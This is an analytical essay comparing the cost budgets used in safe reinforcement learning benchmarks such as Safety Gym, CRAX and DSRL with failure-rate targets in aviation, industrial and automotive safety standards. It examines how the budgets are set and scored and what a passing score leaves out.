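# Cost budgets in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks and the failure rates required of safety-critical systems

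## Two ways to state a safety requirement

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train software to do a task by trial and error while trying to limit the harm it does. They compare methods on simulated tasks, where a trained system commonly passes if it averages no more than 25 units of safety cost per 1,000-step run. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, wants any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur on the order of once in a billion flight hours, or less often.

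Each number limits how often something bad may happen. The cost budget is measured in units of cost over steps and the failure rate in crashes over hours, so these terms need defining before the two can be compared.

### A small robot among hazards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time and after each action receives a reward, a number that scores how well things are going. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, explains that rewarding or punishing an agent's behaviour makes the agent more or less likely to repeat it. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. An episode is one run of the task from start to end.

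*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks. In one task, a small robot that can turn and drive has to reach a goal, marked by a green circle on a flat floor. Other circles mark hazards, which the robot can drive straight through. When the robot reaches the goal, the environment moves the goal somewhere else and leaves the rest of the layout unchanged. Every episode starts with a new random layout, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a route. A later benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium, adopted the task. Its first level with hazards has eight of them, and an episode ends after 1,000 steps (Safety-Gymnasium documentation, *Goal*).

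The reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has moved to the goal since the previous step. It is negative if the robot moves away, and the robot earns a bonus for arriving. Cost is tallied separately. By default, the environment adds 1 for every step the robot is inside a hazard and 0 for every other step. A step with non-zero cost is a violation, so a robot that cuts across a hazard and is inside it for 12 steps commits 12 violations and accumulates a cost of 12. It may well also reach the goal sooner and earn more reward as a result. Ray and colleagues wanted this conflict between reward and cost, because a task in which the fastest behaviour was also the safest would not test safety.

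### The constrained problem in one line

A cost budget, written $d$, is the highest average total cost per episode that a policy may incur and still count as safe. The standard model that combines reward, cost and budget is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and not on the earlier history. In the form that Ray and colleagues used for their experiments, the problem is

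$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is an episode that results from following it, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. The expected value, $\mathbb{E}$, is the average over all possible episodes, which vary with the random layout and any randomness in the robot's movements or the policy. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost is at most $d$.

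Because the budget applies to the average cost, it can allow a few episodes with many violations. If a robot spends exactly 25 steps inside hazards in each of 100 episodes, its average is 25. The average is also 25 if 90 episodes have no violations and the other 10 have 250 each. A budget of 25 allows both. *SteinGate* (2026), a paper on methods for controlling rare bad outcomes, criticizes the standard formula mainly because many safe runs can offset a few catastrophic ones. The formula also limits the total cost rather than the cost of each step, so any single action may still be unsafe.

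A designer can instead limit the probability that an episode's total cost passes some level, the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes, or the expected cost in every state. Researchers have studied all of these, but *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes limiting the expected total cost as the most widely adopted approach. On its new benchmark, *CRAX* counts a policy as safe when its average episode cost stays below 25.

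### A failure rate per hour

Aviation instead counts failure conditions per hour of flight. A failure condition is a state, arising from one or more failures or errors, that affects the aircraft or the people in or near it. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for manufacturers, defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, engineers usually calculate the probability for one typical flight and divide it by the length of that flight in hours.

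A failure-rate target is the highest frequency of a dangerous failure that a regulator or standard allows. The FAA's figure for a catastrophic condition is $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than any single aircraft will fly, so the figure makes sense only for a fleet. Suppose 500 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours before retirement, for a total of 30 million hours. At a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the expected number of occurrences over the life of the fleet is 0.03, so there is about a 3% chance that the condition ever occurs on any of the 500 aircraft.

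For hazardous conditions, one grade less severe than catastrophic, the FAA tolerates rates up to the order of $10^{-7}$ per hour, which is two orders of magnitude, or a hundred times, higher than its limit for catastrophic conditions. The same imaginary fleet would see about three hazardous conditions instead of 0.03 catastrophic ones. Orders of magnitude suit this subject because nobody knows such rates to within a few per cent. The FAA reads "on the order of" loosely, so a calculated rate for a catastrophic condition can still pass if it is within a factor of three of the target.

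The target applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, and an aircraft has many. The FAA presents the target as a guideline that supplements engineering judgment, and also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

### Why researchers took safety out of the reward

Instead of setting a budget, a designer could subtract a penalty from the hazard robot's reward for every step it spends inside a hazard. The agent would then maximise the expected total of $r_t - w\,c_t$, where the weight $w$ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of cost. This is the older and simpler way to discourage unsafe behaviour, but Ray and colleagues objected to it on two grounds.

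Their main objection is that designers have no "invertible map" between a desired level of safety and the correct weight that they could check before training. Each weight leads to some level of safety, but the designer learns which one only by training a policy and counting its violations, so nobody can calculate $w$ from a limit such as "at most 25 unsafe steps". A weight that is too low produces an unsafe policy, and one that is too high may keep the robot from learning anything useful, because staying clear of every hazard earns more reward than looking for the goal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the first error with a seemingly large penalty of 100 for a collision. An agent trained with this penalty may still collide if it expects more reward elsewhere or if its estimates of future reward are poor.

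*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) attributes the lack of a formula for the weight to the dynamics of the environment. The right weight depends on the probability that each action leads to each next state, and reinforcement learning assumes that the designer does not know these probabilities.

Sometimes trial and error cannot find a suitable penalty weight because none exists. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints across deep learning, gives a simple example. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, on condition that $\sin x$ does not exceed a set level, say 0.5. The answer is $x = \pi/6$, where the sine is exactly 0.5. Replacing the condition with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + w \sin x$ instead. For every $w$ below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$,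 where the sine is 1, double the permitted level. For every $w$ above 1, it is at 0, where the sine is 0 and the cosine is at its largest. At $w = 1$ the two ends tie. The penalty therefore leads either to a breach of the condition or to more caution than it requires, and no weight gives $x = \pi/6$.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same difficulty in a reinforcement learning task with only three states. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it may stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Suppose each step earns a reward of 1 at the base and $w$ in either region. If $w$ is below 1, the best policy returns to the base every second step, so the agent spends only half of its time in the two regions combined instead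 of the required two thirds. If $w$ is above 1, the best policy enters one region and never leaves. If $w = 1$, all policies score the same, so the reward does not favor the required one. Giving the two regions different weights does not help, because the agent then visits only the region with the higher weight.

Both examples are simplified, and neither proves that no penalty would work for the hazard robot. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a correct weight exists when the objective and the constraint are both convex, which means roughly that each has a graph shaped like a single bowl. With neural networks, they rarely are.

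Ray and colleagues also objected that a weight can produce a careful policy by the end of training without limiting the harm the agent does while it learns. This harm does not matter in a simulator, but they expected training to move into the real world, where it would.

With a constraint, the designer sets the required result and the algorithm finds the weight. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, explains this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine once, and if trips pay well enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Under constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. Lagrangian methods, which are common in this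 field, automate that adjustment. At any given moment, however, they are still solving a problem with fixed weights, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that, on the three-state example, they do not settle on a policy that meets the requirement.

### The look of an engineering requirement

A budget has several features that an engineer would recognise and that a penalty weight lacks. It is stated in the units that matter, such as unsafe steps or collisions, whereas a weight is an exchange rate with no meaning outside its own task. An agent also either meets a budget or misses it. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this supports accountability, because other people can check and contest the stated level, and anyone who relaxes it does so openly. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. Ray and colleagues apply the same strictness when comparing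 agents, ranking any agent that exceeds its budget below every agent that keeps to it, regardless of reward.

They also drew the connection with engineering themselves. They described making a system safe as keeping its state and behaviour away from the circumstances that lead to harm, and cited NASA's general safety requirements as an example of this approach. OpenAI also suggested that governments might one day use such measures to create safety standards.

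The likeness calls for caution because a policy can satisfy a constraint and still do a kind of harm that the cost function leaves out. Ray and colleagues discuss this criticism at length. They answer partly that people could teach cost functions by example, as they already do with rewards, and partly that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. That is plausible, though they offer it as a conjecture.

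The threshold of 25 on the right-hand side of the formula is also hard to justify. Ray and colleagues defend thresholds by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower value no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit of 25 doesn't seem to be such a point, because if the hazards stand for anything real, a robot that spends five steps inside them is safer than one that spends 25. The argument therefore supports using a constraint but gives very little reason to choose this particular limit. The same paper describes the threshold as a hyperparameter, a setting that the experimenter picks, and Safety Gym itself prescribes no value.

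Comparing the cost budget of 25 with the failure rate of one in a billion raises three questions. The first is whether they measure the same thing, since the budget limits steps inside a painted circle and the failure rate limits events that kill people. The second is whether any method can train a policy to reach a very low rate of violations. The third is whether a feasible amount of testing could demonstrate that a policy had reached one.

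## How benchmarks set and score cost budgets

The cost budget of 25 began as a setting in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym experiments. Later researchers kept, raised or lowered it, and when they gave a reason, it was usually about how well a task separates good algorithms from poor ones.

### Twenty-five unsafe steps in a thousand

Safety Gym can assign a cost for contact with five kinds of object: hazard circles, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons that the robot should not press. At every step the simulator returns a separate cost for each kind and one aggregate cost. A designer could therefore allow some time inside hazards but almost no collisions with gremlins. Ray and colleagues set a single budget in their experiments, using the aggregate cost, which was 1 if anything unsafe happened at that step and 0 otherwise. A robot that hit a vase while standing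 in a hazard therefore added 1 unit, not 2. The FAA, by contrast, applies its limit to each failure condition separately.

A budget of 25 allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode. Ray and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to a system's human designer. They do not derive their own value from a safety requirement, but list it among the experimental settings, near neural network size and the number of steps per training batch.

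The budget also implies a target for the whole training run. The cost rate is the total cost of a training run divided by its total number of steps. A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025, and a run at or below that rate stayed within the budget on average across its training episodes. Ray and colleagues wanted a measure that covers everything the agent does while learning, including its early mistakes. They took their scores from training and describe no separate test episodes.

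They compared five methods on 18 tasks and trained each method three times per task, each time from a different random starting point, or seed. Two of the methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), are standard ones that maximise reward and ignore cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a self-adjusting penalty on cost. The fifth, constrained policy optimization (CPO), calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update. To combine results from tasks with very different costs, Ray and colleagues measured how far each policy exceeded the budget as a share of PPO's excess on the same task:

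$$\text{normalised violation} = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d}$$

Here $J_c$ is the policy's average cost per episode and $J_c^{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's. A score of 0 means the policy stayed within the budget, and a score of 1 means it exceeded the budget by as much as PPO did, which was trained without the budget constraint.

Averaged over all 18 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.026 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.018, so both ended close to the budget. CPO scored 0.593. This surprised Ray and colleagues, because CPO had satisfied its constraints on the tasks in its original paper, and they inferred that the Safety Gym tasks were harder. Keeping to the budget reduced return (total reward per episode). The two Lagrangian methods earned 24% and 33% of PPO's return, while CPO earned 78%. With a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian stayed near the budget but did not learn to do the task, and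 its average return was zero.

Because of the maximum in the formula, a policy with an average cost of 24 gets the same violation score as a policy with no cost at all. Ray and colleagues partly compensated for this. Between two agents that both keep to the budget, they prefer the one with the lower cost rate over training, provided its return is no worse. Some later benchmarks dropped this preference.

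### The same number on different tasks

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on a maintained version of the same physics simulator. They kept its three robots and three tasks and added more robots, tasks with speed limits, multi-agent tasks, and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. They also released SafePO, a library of 16 training algorithms, and compared them in 54 environments. In their formal problem statement, each cost function has its own threshold, which can take any value.

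Researchers still use a budget of 25 with the new benchmark, even on tasks where a violation means something else. Tomilin and colleagues used it to train a four-legged robot on the Safety-Gymnasium speed-limit task, where a violation is a time step at more than 2.62 metres per second. They wanted to check that their own benchmark, CRAX, behaved similarly. With PPO-Lagrangian, the cost per episode settled around 25 in both simulators.

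CRAX sets a budget of 25 for all eight of its tasks, at each of three difficulty levels, but episode lengths differ. An episode of the robot-arm task lasts 200 steps, so the budget allows an average cost of 0.125 per step. On tasks with 2,000 steps it allows 0.0125, a tenth as much. The cost of an unsafe step also varies by task. It is fixed when a robot breaks the speed limit or puts down a foot it should keep raised, but on other tasks it grows with how far the robot has gone into a hazard or risen above a height limit, so a total cost of 25 can mean many more than 25 unsafe steps.

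Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15 and 35. The policies adapted to each budget, and tightening it by 10 lost substantially more reward than loosening it by 10 gained. To explain why budgets might differ, they contrast driving, where they consider perfect safety unattainable in some circumstances, with nuclear reactor control, which tolerates no margin for error. Their lowest budget, 15, is still far looser than reactor control would require.

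Budgets vary more in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes without acting in the environment. The standard benchmark, Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), dates from 2023 and draws its tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a similar suite called Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. Its creators tested each method at budgets of 20, 40 and 80 or 10, 20 and 40, depending on the task. Papers using DSRL usually report a normalised cost, which is the average episode cost divided by the budget, so a policy passes if it scores 1 or less.

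Some later work on DSRL uses stricter budgets. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced FOCAL, a method tested with a budget of 10 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 on the others. Both figures come from the paper on FISOR, an earlier offline method. Of the eight methods compared, only FISOR and FOCAL passed on all 26 tasks. A budget of 10 still allows unsafe behaviour in 1% of the steps of a 1,000-step episode.

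*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the budget as varying between deployments. Most offline methods train a policy for one budget and must retrain it for another. Bai and colleagues train a single policy that takes the desired cost as an input, so a user can change it after training. This fits the original idea that the designer of a particular system sets the threshold, but it leaves open how the designer should choose it.

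| Benchmark | Budget per episode | Steps per episode | Cost of an unsafe step | Episodes behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, in the original experiments | 25 | 1,000 | 1, whatever the cause | Training episodes |
| Safety-Gymnasium speed-limit task, as run by Tomilin and colleagues | 25 | 1,000 | 1 | Training episodes |
| DSRL | 20, 40 and 80, or 10, 20 and 40; later also 10 or 5 | 1,000 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks; varies elsewhere | Depends on the task | 20 per trained policy in the FOCAL experiments |
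| CRAX | 25 | 200 to 2,000 | Fixed on some tasks, graded by severity on others | 128 per trained policy |

The last entry in the table is uncertain because Tomilin and colleagues describe their scores in the main text as averages over 128 evaluation episodes, but in an appendix as sums from training episodes. Either way, there are enough episodes to estimate an average, but far too few to reveal a violation that occurs once in a million episodes.

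### Why harder tasks get looser budgets

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) gives the clearest explanation of why budgets are set at particular levels. It studies how an agent can learn an unwritten safety constraint from judgments about which of two episodes is safer. Li, Ruan and Geng tested their method on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks and gave harder tasks larger budgets. The budget is 5 on three tasks with a speed limit and 20 on Goal. It is 35 on Push, where the robot has to move a box to the goal, and 40 on Button, where it has to press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles.

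They call this standard practice and defend it by arguing that a single budget makes the test uninformative. A loose budget hardly constrains the agent on easy tasks, while a tight one makes hard tasks infeasible, so every method fails on them.

To check this, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a budget of 20 on every task. They compared PPO-Lagrangian, a reference method with access to the true costs, with three methods that had to learn the constraint from comparisons that a program generated from those costs. On Push, with the usual budget of 35, PPO-Lagrangian had an average return of 4.77, and the other three had 4.09, 3.20 and 1.07. With a budget of 20, the averages were 1.81, 1.90, 1.77 and 0.73, in the same order. The top three methods were now too close to rank by return.

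Li and colleagues say that returns on both Push and Button collapsed to near zero. This slightly overstates the drop on Push, where the top three methods kept between 38% and 55% of their earlier return. One of them also still stood out on safety, with an average cost of about 28 against the budget of 20. But they are right in their main point that a budget most methods can meet only by giving up on the task is of little use for judging which method is better.

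On the three speed-limit tasks, the uniform budget of 20 was four times the usual budget of 5. Under the looser budget, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost rose from about 5 to about 20 on every task, while its return rose by only 1% to 7%. The policies committed roughly four times as many violations for very little extra reward because the budget allowed it. At least on these tasks, a budget well below 20 is compatible with good performance.

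CRAX sets a uniform cost budget of 25 across a wider range of tasks, and how strict that budget is depends on the task. At the easiest level, PPO, which ignores cost, ended with an average cost of 15.0 on a task where a two-legged walker has to step around hazards and 20.2 on one where a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, so it passed both. On the humanoid's speed-limit task its average cost was 1,153, which a method would have to cut by about 98% to pass.

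In offline learning, the recorded data also limit how low a budget can usefully go. Bai and colleagues analysed policies that take a target return and a target cost as input and are meant to produce an episode that matches both. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the policy that collected the data produces an episode with that return and cost. Their bound on the mismatch between the targets and the results grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If safe and successful episodes are rare in the data, asking for a high return and a low cost may therefore produce neither. A particular policy may do better than the bound guarantees, but the bound suggests why an offline benchmark would choose budgets that a fair number of its recorded episodes meet.

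All of this is reasonable for a research benchmark, because researchers need tasks on which a better algorithm gets a better score. Tomilin and colleagues say they designed CRAX to be neither immediately solvable nor so hard that progress is impossible. It becomes a problem only when someone reads "safe" in a results table as a statement about acceptable risk. The FAA tolerates a lower failure rate when the consequences are worse, however hard the system is to build. Li and colleagues instead tolerate a higher cost on harder tasks, regardless of the consequences.

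Some budgets are below 10. Li and colleagues also tested two highway-driving tasks with a budget of 0.1, where the agent incurs a cost for leaving the road, speeding or getting too close to other vehicles. Their method's average cost was 0.07 on one task and 0.08 on the other. How strict the budget is depends on the cost of a single unsafe step in that simulator, which may not be 1.

### What a passing score leaves out

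Many policies pass only narrowly, because constrained methods tend to use up their budget. On the easiest version of CRAX's Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 24.9 and counted as safe. Another constrained method, FOCOPS, earned more reward but had an average cost of 25.1 and counted as unsafe. With ten training runs per method, the uncertainty in scores on this task is around 5%, so the 0.2 difference between the two methods is too small to be meaningful. Across all eight tasks and three levels, PPO-Lagrangian passed 23 of 24 times, failing once with a cost of 25.3.

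This behaviour is optimal in the constrained problem whenever unsafe steps earn extra reward. Tomilin and colleagues treat unused budget as a shortcoming, and describe some policies on the walker's hazard task as overly conservative because they underuse it. They count a win for the method that earns the most reward with a cost below 25. On the easiest speed-limit task for the humanoid, PPO-Lagrangian won with an average cost of 12.0. PPO with a fixed penalty earned 91% as much reward with an average cost of 1.0, but its lower cost didn't count towards a win.

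A policy can also stay within its cost budget by doing very little. On the hardest version of a CRAX task in which a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping certain feet off the ground, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 1.4 and a reward of 0.0. Tomilin and colleagues count this policy as safe in their percentages, just like one that performs the task. The safety percentage alone doesn't separate the two, but readers can tell them apart by the rewards, which the paper lists alongside the costs.

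#### Averages over episodes and training runs

These tasks do produce the bad episodes that an average can hide. Li and colleagues explain that one violation often leads to others. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position for the next several steps, so its cost keeps growing. When they sampled 5,000 episodes of the Goal task, the cost distribution had a heavy right tail, meaning that a minority of episodes had costs far above the rest. An average over 20 episodes therefore depends a good deal on how many of these high-cost episodes it happens to include.

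Averaging over training runs can hide a policy that fails. FOCAL passed on the harder of two DSRL tasks in which a car drives to a goal, with a normalised cost of 0.65, but Keswani and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three training runs behind that figure. Because costs cannot be negative, three runs can have this mean and standard deviation only if two have costs close to zero and the third has a cost of about 1.9. One of the three policies therefore had an average cost of about 19 against a budget of 10.

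Three runs is common, and Ray and colleagues also used three. Tomilin and colleagues tested how reliable this is by training every method 20 times on each of their easiest tasks. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval extended on average about 40% above and below the mean score. With five runs it extended 22%, and it narrowed only slowly with more runs. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the interval from all 20 because the first three scores happened to be similar. A small spread across three runs is therefore weak evidence that a method is consistent.

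FOCAL also aims for a stricter standard of safety than its score measures. During training it estimates which states still allow the agent to avoid every future violation. It maximises reward in those states and tries to reduce future violations in the others. Its average cost rounded to zero on 10 of the 26 tasks, and its normalised cost on one of the driving tasks was 0.94, close to the limit. The DSRL protocol, which Keswani and colleagues followed to compare FOCAL with earlier methods, counts all of these results as passes. They state that their results show safety in terms of average episode cost, and do not show that the constraint held in every state.

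#### Severity and duration

Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step, whether the robot clips the edge of a hazard, drives through the middle or runs into a moving object. CRAX partly addresses this with graded costs. In the walker's hazard task, the cost of a misplaced foot is proportional to the square of its depth inside the hazard, so a foot a tenth of the way from the edge to the centre adds a hundredth as much as a foot at the centre. Falling over adds a separate cost. Graded costs reflect severity better but make the total harder to interpret, since the same 25 units may come from a few bad steps or many slight ones.

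The total also doesn't reflect how unsafe steps are spread over time. A robot that stays in a hazard for 25 consecutive steps and one that touches the edge of a hazard for a single step on 25 separate occasions both have a cost of 25. If the hazard were a patch of hot floor, the first robot would probably be damaged and the second might not be.

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) proposed a measure that separates these cases, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps. It is the length of the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost in each episode, averaged over episodes. The robot that stays in the hazard scores 25, and the robot with 25 brief contacts scores 1. They proposed it mainly for judging how safely an agent explores during training, where a long violation suggests that the agent cannot get out of an unsafe situation.

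The measure does not reflect how often violations happen, so it works best alongside the total cost. A robot with one brief contact in an episode scores 1, and so does a robot with 200. Duration is also only a rough proxy for harm, since a full-speed collision that ends within a single step also scores 1.

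## What failure-rate targets require and how they are justified

Engineers who work to a safety standard have to set a failure-rate limit before they know how hard it will be to meet. They list the ways a system could hurt someone, grade each by the severity of the harm, and look up how often the standard tolerates harm of that severity. They then have to show that the design stays below that frequency. Makers of aircraft, industrial equipment and cars all follow this pattern, but they use different units and numbers, and most of the numbers apply more narrowly than they seem to.

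### Severity classes in aviation

An aircraft manufacturer starts with a functional hazard assessment, a systematic review of what the aircraft's systems do and what would happen if each function failed. The manufacturer's engineers place every failure condition in one of five severity classes. The FAA sets no limit for conditions that have no effect on safety. For each of the other four classes, it gives a limit in words and a matching average probability per flight hour.

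| Severity class | Typical effects | Limit in words | Limit per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | Probable | $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, passengers in distress and possibly injured | Remote | $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | $10^{-7}$ |
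| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | $10^{-9}$ |

The terms are also defined in words. A remote condition may occur several times across a number of aircraft but is not expected on every one. An extremely improbable condition is not expected to occur at all during the life of all aircraft of one type. The numerical limits fit these definitions fairly well. In the imaginary fleet described earlier, with 500 aircraft and 30 million flight hours, a major condition at its limit would occur about 300 times, or less than once per aircraft.

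The FAA also restricts averaging. If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the manufacturer may not spread its risk over the hours of cruising. It must divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. A landing fault with a probability of $4 \times 10^{-9}$ per flight would average $5 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour over an eight-hour flight, which is within the limit for a catastrophic condition. Under the FAA's rule it counts as $4 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, which exceeds the limit even with the factor of three that the FAA allows for uncertainty.

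### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. According to the history that the FAA gives in its guidance, the British aviation authority in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, which gave a ceiling of $10^{-7}$ per hour for all such accidents together. To check a real aircraft against that ceiling, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, and the authority found this onerous and somewhat impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

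$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

All three inputs are round numbers. The first describes how safe flying was at the time, the second is a rough estimate, and the third is an assumption made to avoid a longer calculation. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit, their combined failure rate would be three times the ceiling.

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the values because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is decent evidence for the method as a whole but weaker evidence for the number, since the same aircraft also had backup systems, inspections and a rule against catastrophic single failures. The FAA warns that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculation meeting $10^{-9}$ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition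 can occur. Still, the derivation starts from fatal accidents and a judgment about how many to tolerate, while the cost budget of 25 has no comparable basis.

Manufacturers cannot wait a billion hours to see whether they have met the target, so they calculate the failure rate instead. Suppose two computers perform a critical function, either can do it alone, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both computers fail during the same one-hour flight is $10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$, a tenth of what the target allows. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both computers, such as a lost power supply or the same mistake in both programs, the probability of losing both rises to about $10^{-7}$, and the design misses the target by a factor of 100. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures as a single failure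 unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

### Per demand and per hour

Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in the late 1990s. According to Ladkin (2008), the British Health and Safety Executive uses it to judge whether a system's builders have made its risk "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires. The standard covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly or failing safely.

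Its targets apply to individual safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Engineers estimate the risk without the safety function, and the function has to reduce that risk to a level they can tolerate. Each further tenfold reduction needed raises the required safety integrity level (SIL) by one, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. If even SIL 4 would not reduce the risk enough, the designers have to add some other protection, such as a mechanical relief valve.

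| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The per-demand column is for protection systems that seldom have to act. An emergency shutdown may sit idle for years, and a fault in it does no harm until someone needs it. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula for the target:

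$$\text{allowed probability of failure per demand} = \frac{h}{d},$$

where $h$ is the tolerable rate of the hazardous event and $d$ is the rate at which demands arise. Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, and the operator can tolerate a rupture once in 20,000 years. The shutdown may fail at most once in 2,000 demands. That is a probability of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, which falls in the band for SIL 3.

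The per-hour column is for functions that act continuously or very often, such as keeping a machine below a safe speed. A dangerous failure of such a function can cause harm almost at once, so the limit applies to the rate of failure itself. A trained policy that continuously steers a robot would belong in this column if people's safety depended on its steering.

The per-demand and per-hour columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year (8,760). A shutdown system that faces one demand a year and fails once in 10,000 demands allows one dangerous event in 10,000 years, or about $10^{-8}$ per hour, so the columns roughly agree at that demand rate. With rarer demands, the same SIL produces fewer accidents, so converting one figure into the other requires knowing how often demands arise. Even the strictest per-hour band extends down only to $10^{-9}$, the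 FAA's upper limit for a catastrophic condition.

### Two kinds of target for road vehicles

Car makers use ISO 26262, a standard related to IEC 61508. They grade each hazard by its severity, by how often a vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and by how easily the driver can keep control. These grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Each hazard also has a safety goal, such as "the airbag does not fire without a crash". At ASIL D, random hardware failures should violate the safety goal less than $10^{-8}$ times per hour. At ASIL C the target is $10^{-7}$. The standard recommends the same $10^{-7}$ at ASIL B and has no such target at ASIL A.

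The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems for fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. A footnote adds that, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU, an "indicative" criterion of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered". A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

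The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 and left the footnote unchanged. It added a section on automated valet parking, where cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path. The collision requirement has no failure rate attached, and approval authorities check it with a set of test scenarios.

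A rate of $10^{-7}$ is one death in ten million hours. Until the amendment, the approval scheme for driverless vehicles allowed at most 1,500 vehicles of one type to be registered per year. If 1,500 such vehicles each ran 3,000 hours a year, a fleet that exactly met the criterion would cause about one death every two years.

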